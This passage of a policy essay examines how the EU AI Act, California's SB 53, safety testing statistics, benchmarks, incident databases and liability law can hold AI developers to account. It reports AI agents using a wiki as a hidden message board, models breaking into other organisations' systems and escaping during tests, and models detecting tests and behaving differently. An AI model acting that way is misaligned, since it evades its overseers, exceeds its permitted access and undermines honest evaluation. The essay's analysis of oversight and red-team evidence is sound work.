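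In California the second developer would probably avoid penalties. In the EU it has to defend the 30 per cent figure to the AI Office, which can reject it as inappropriate. The Office can also ask why a competitor chose half that figure, since it will have seen the first company's framework. But the AI Office does not approve models before release. It normally receives the report by the day the model goes on sale, and a developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one at once. The company's judgement therefore applies until the Commission has the time and evidence to overrule it.

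### The Commission's powers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists four powers that the Commission can use against developers of general-purpose models.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand access to do so |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
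| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20bn could therefore face a fine of €600m, whereas SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request, even if it never proves that the model was dangerous. Before ordering changes, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

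A recall might worry a developer more than a fine. Under data protection law, AI companies responded much faster to a ban or the threat of one than to fines. But a recall would take the model away from businesses that had built products on it, so the Commission is unlikely to order one without strong evidence.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

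Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. Others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

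The summer's incidents soon drew more attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen points out that the timing matters because OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew of the incident weeks before confirming it publicly. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do next.

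In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

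On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 supports this argument to some extent, since it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, a developer could test a dangerous model carelessly and still comply, as long as it had not put that model on the market.

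### Thirty-six people

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They also warned that strong candidates would go elsewhere unless the Commission paid more and hired faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

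The number would matter less if developers' documents were reliable. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. Several campaign groups organised the letter, and Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI safety. But their point about verification is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, where false readings were common until someone repeated the measurements.

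The Commission has the legal power to run its own tests on a model and compare the results with the developer's report, much as it bought chargers and toys to check Temu's risk assessment. It seems to be preparing to do so. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, opened a channel for whistleblowers and used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on evaluating these models. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has not yet published a case in which its own test contradicted a developer's report.

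Slow enforcement is another problem. The quickest of the three fines under the Digital Services Act came 19 months after the case opened. If an AI case opened in December 2026 and took as long, the fine would come in July 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

### A postponement and a ban

The Act also requires risk management, data quality controls, and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems. The duties remain largely the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and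 says the EU has only given itself more time.

The same amendment added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

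This ban concerns what a system produces, so a good risk assessment is no defence for an app that generates nude images of people from their photographs. Compliance is also easier to check than under Article 55, because an inspector can upload a photograph of a consenting colleague and see what the app produces, without reading the company's documents. The penalties are higher too, with fines for prohibited practices reaching €35m or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

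A company could still game the ban by blocking only the obvious requests an inspector would try, so inspectors have to vary their wording. Inspectors also cannot test this simply for child abuse images, which are illegal to make. The method works only because the harmful output is easy to recognise. No inspector can establish with one request that a model would not help a skilled group build a weapon, or that it would not escape its developer's control.

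### Eight practitioners and fourteen requirements

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied how the people who have to carry out the Act's requirements see them. In November 2025 they held a 90-minute workshop at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed 14 requirements, most of them from the rules for high-risk systems, and agreed on how much effort each would take and how much impact it would have.

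The developers rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". They called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and saw the formal process as something for auditors. Some of their doubts came from the law itself. For example, the EU had promised small companies a simpler documentation template but had not yet published it.

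The team was much keener on keeping logs of what the AI system does. The Act requires logs for tracing risks, and the team already wanted them for investigating customers' complaints. One engineer said that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, but "now we can trace exactly what happened". This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that rewarding a measured task helps most when it also makes the unmeasured one easier.

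The company already held an international certificate for managing AI, yet its governance work had existed mostly in one officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. This is a mild case of decoupling, with no sign of bad faith. After the workshop, some participants said they saw more overlap between complying with the law and improving the product, but seven of the eight participants still agreed that the requirements competed with product improvements for time and money.

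Eight people at one company cannot show how common these views are. The startup's products were not high-risk, so nobody there had dealt with a regulator under these rules. The first author was also the company's AI governance officer and had a professional interest in the workshop's success, and colleagues may have been polite. An outside facilitator helped run the session, which reduces this problem somewhat. Engineers at a frontier model developer, which has far more staff and a more dangerous product, might rate risk management differently.

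The ratings also measure what seemed useful to the participants. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not conclude that the disliked requirements are unnecessary, because outsiders need evidence to oversee a company that has its own interests. An engineer gains little from a description of a system she built, but an accident investigator has to know what the company tested and which warnings it received. Regulators can also compare a written claim with test results, and the Commission can separately fine a company for giving it a false answer. A document can be worth producing for the public even if everyone who worked on it found it tedious, but someone outside the company has to read it and sometimes check whether it is true.

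### What 161 studies have measured

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. They found that practitioners know more about the possible harms of AI than they used to, companies have made responsible AI work more routine, and more teams use toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lack training and support from management, and general-purpose guidelines often don't suit their particular products. Deng and colleagues want regulators to favour rules that companies can implement and to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". They also suggest that companies start building expertise when they expect a law, so even a postponed rule could be useful.

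The evidence comes mostly from what practitioners say about their work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. About 80 per cent of the studies included people in the United States, while 62 studies included people in Britain or elsewhere in Europe and only nine included people in Asia. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They read all the papers themselves, without using generative AI.

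Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so the review offers little evidence on whether any particular document or procedure made an AI system safer. It can show that companies have more policies and specialists than before, and that staff find some of the policies hard to use.

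## Whether AI developers can be held to measured results

California and the EU require developers to assess and manage risk, but neither sets a number that a model must meet. A legislature that wanted an outcome-based rule could set a pass mark on a safety test, limit the number of incidents, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. All three work better for common harms than for rare and very large ones.

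### What a clean test proves

Suppose a law allowed a model to give a harmful answer to no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. A tester sends *n* such requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 clean trials the tester can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below the legal limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

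*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight widely used AI test suites. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 1 in 701. The suites are still useful for common failures, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts and seven of the eight have at least that many.

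Testing for rarer failures takes many more runs. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). If a mathematical proof covers 99 per cent of the cases the program will meet, testers need only a hundredth as many runs. This method suits ordinary software better than a chatbot, whose correct behaviour is hard to define mathematically.

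A legal pass mark of no failures in 30,000 trials would also produce some wrong verdicts. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests, a tenth of the rate the law allows, would still fail the test 26 per cent of the time. A model at the legal limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time, but if its developer could take the test ten times with fresh prompts and report the best result, its chance of passing would rise to 40 per cent. The regulator would therefore have to control how often a developer takes the test.

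### Test prompts and real requests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial provides new information. Test designers often write one prompt and vary its wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 versions of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 30,000 prompts count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900.

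Published results often leave out the information a reader would need to make this correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that the number of harmful responses matters more to the public than the number of prompts that produced them, because users receive individual responses.

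The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most real users are not attacking anything, so this does not show that the tests differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

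Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately. If one wording in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, even someone who tries wordings at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding one within 10,000 attempts, and can then share it. Models also increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts than a fixed set of prompts allows. In an example from Kaur, a team of experts can break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 requests rather than once in 1,000. But if the team could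 also break 85 per cent of safe models, failing to break a model would lower the odds that it is unsafe by only a third. Developers can check a team's success rate by having it attack a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost none publish the result.

### What safety scores measure

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, using the combination that best captured how the models differed. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on ability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

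| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

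About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A developer could have met a pass mark on any of the first three in the table by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The gains may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But a pass mark would not have made developers do anything they were not already doing. The same growth in ability also gave models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

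The models in that study are now obsolete, but researchers have found further problems since. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so its score does not distinguish between an agent that refuses the task and one that tries but is too weak to finish it. A small model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it was the worst at recognising harmless records.

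The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scoring methods. One benchmark's own method rated 97 per cent of its answers unsafe, while another method rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ranked 13 models, leaving out the method that had rated nearly every answer unsafe. Across the remaining combinations of prompts and scoring methods, the safest and least safe models moved relatively little, but one model in the middle ranged over nine places. A company near a legal pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on who chose the scoring method.

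Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. They also found that 81 per cent tested only for risks researchers had already defined. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by writing its own prompts, keeping them secret and fixing the scoring method, but it would still test only for dangers it had thought of.

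### Counting incidents

Counting actual harm avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, and when the harm is common, regulators can also distinguish a real change from chance. If a chatbot causes about 1,000 recorded cases of fraud a year, chance typically moves the count by around 3 per cent, so a regulator would notice a drop of 20 per cent. With only four cases a year, chance typically moves the count by half, which could hide a drop of that size.

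AI incidents are hard to count reliably. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and media reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years also keep changing as people add old cases.

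An incident has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, the database would contain 1 in 64 of all incidents.

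Some kinds of incident are more likely than others to be missing from the databases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that databases favour newsworthy events over technical ones in which nobody dies. Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Large companies in English-speaking countries also get more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, but this partly reflects how many people use and write about OpenAI's products.

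A rising count of reported incidents may therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists pay more attention to it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes analysing incidents as epidemiologists analyse cases of disease, by dividing the count by the amount of use, correcting for late reports and using search data to estimate public attention. This would help show trends across the industry, but it would be a weaker basis for fining one company, because the company often holds the best data on both incidents and use.

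A fine for each incident would also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The developer with the best monitoring could report the most incidents, just as large American factories reported more injuries after OSHA fined some of them for poor record-keeping. Fining a company for hiding an incident rather than for having one reduces this problem but makes the rule process-based.

For catastrophes, incident counts come too late to be useful. By the same reasoning as for test prompts, ten years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly risk is below about 26 per cent. Showing that the risk is below 1 per cent would take about 300 years without one, and AI models change far too quickly for the early years to be good evidence about the later ones. Near misses are more frequent and so more informative, but California's SB 53 does not require developers to report most of them.

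### Making developers pay for harm

Liability does not require a regulator to write a test or a list of approved safeguards. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will save money with any safeguard that works, including one that no regulator has thought of. It can also act on what it alone knows about its model. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* accepts that liability law encourages responsible behaviour in this way but argues that AI makes the law hard to apply.

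One difficulty is deciding what counts as careless. Some American courts use the Learned Hand formula, under which a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. For an accident that would cost €10bn, leaving out a precaution that costs €5m a year is careless if the precaution would have cut the yearly chance of the accident by more than 1 in 2,000. If such an accident has never happened, a court has no reliable way to measure such a small change. Victims also have to prove that the model caused their loss, which is hard when someone who planned an attack with a chatbot might have found the same instructions elsewhere.

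The EU has made proof somewhat easier. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, a victim must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the company defies a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

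Lawsuits are also slow and often end without a ruling. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle this case and several others. A settlement compensates the family, but it leaves other developers without a ruling on how much care the law requires. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025 on similar grounds. These cases concern individual deaths, while California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may give a court its first chance to decide what a developer owes the public when a model escapes.

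Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a weakness in a model causes 1,000 small accidents for every disaster costing €100bn. A court could add €100m to the damages for each small accident, so the company would pay for the disaster in advance. These damages would give companies a reason to prevent near misses, but a jury would have to estimate how likely each one was to become a disaster.

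Legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. Herbosch describes a Rhode Island bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. California's SB 813 would have let a developer use a safety certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers met certain documentation and transparency requirements. In May 2025, the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked the two state bills, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

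The certificate and the documentation requirements would bring process-based rules back into liability law. They would give developers more certainty, and a good certifier might improve their safeguards. But a developer could also use a certificate to persuade a court not to ask whether its safeguards worked, as American employers did with their anti-discrimination policies.

An insurer that wants to charge more for weak safeguards also needs to know how often losses occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of AI insurance, relies partly on the AI Incident Database but says the database probably misses many incidents. Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. For a catastrophe that has never happened,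 an insurer would have no loss records and would have to rely on the same tests and company documents as a regulator.

### Four positions on the design of the law

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue for management-based rules because they think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compare good regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only if someone holds the other end. Their position assumes that a regulator cannot define one measurable result for all uses of AI but can tell whether a company manages its risks well. The second assumption is more doubtful, since auditors of large platforms mostly checked whether documents existed.

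Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, expect measurement to improve. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, such as that frontier models should be safe and secure, while regulators closely supervise how developers apply them. As knowledge grows, regulators should replace some principles with specific rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that specific rules can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They also assume that regulators, despite their limited expertise, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they call on governments to build up regulators' capacity urgently. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit suggests that capacity has grown slowly. More specific rules would not necessarily be outcome-based, because a developer can follow a test procedure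 exactly whatever the result.

Herbosch prefers a few narrow procedural duties, such as recording how a model performed in tests and what the developer did to improve it. These would support existing liability and discrimination law, which would still decide who pays for harm. Herbosch considers such duties cheap and praises the parts of the EU's AI Act and SB 53 that work this way. The position depends on courts being able to use good records to assess harm after it happens. That is plausible for a biased hiring tool or a defective chatbot, but less so for a disaster that bankrupts the developer. It also depends on the records being honest, even though the developer knows that an opponent in court may later read them.

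Advocates of outcome-based rules want results to determine what a company owes or may do. Weil's version assumes that courts can trace harm to a developer and put a price on harm that nearly happened. Another version would set a maximum probability of disaster in advance. Yu and colleagues point out that safety engineers already set target probabilities for dangerous failures in industrial systems, and they want AI benchmarks to estimate likelihood and severity in a similar way. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough.

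Testers can more easily measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because they are looking for something it can do fairly often. A few hundred trials can show whether a model completes a dangerous laboratory task 10 or 20 per cent of the time, if it is not hiding its ability. The trials don't measure how often someone will use that ability to cause harm, so a law based on such a threshold would still need to specify which safeguards a capable model must have.
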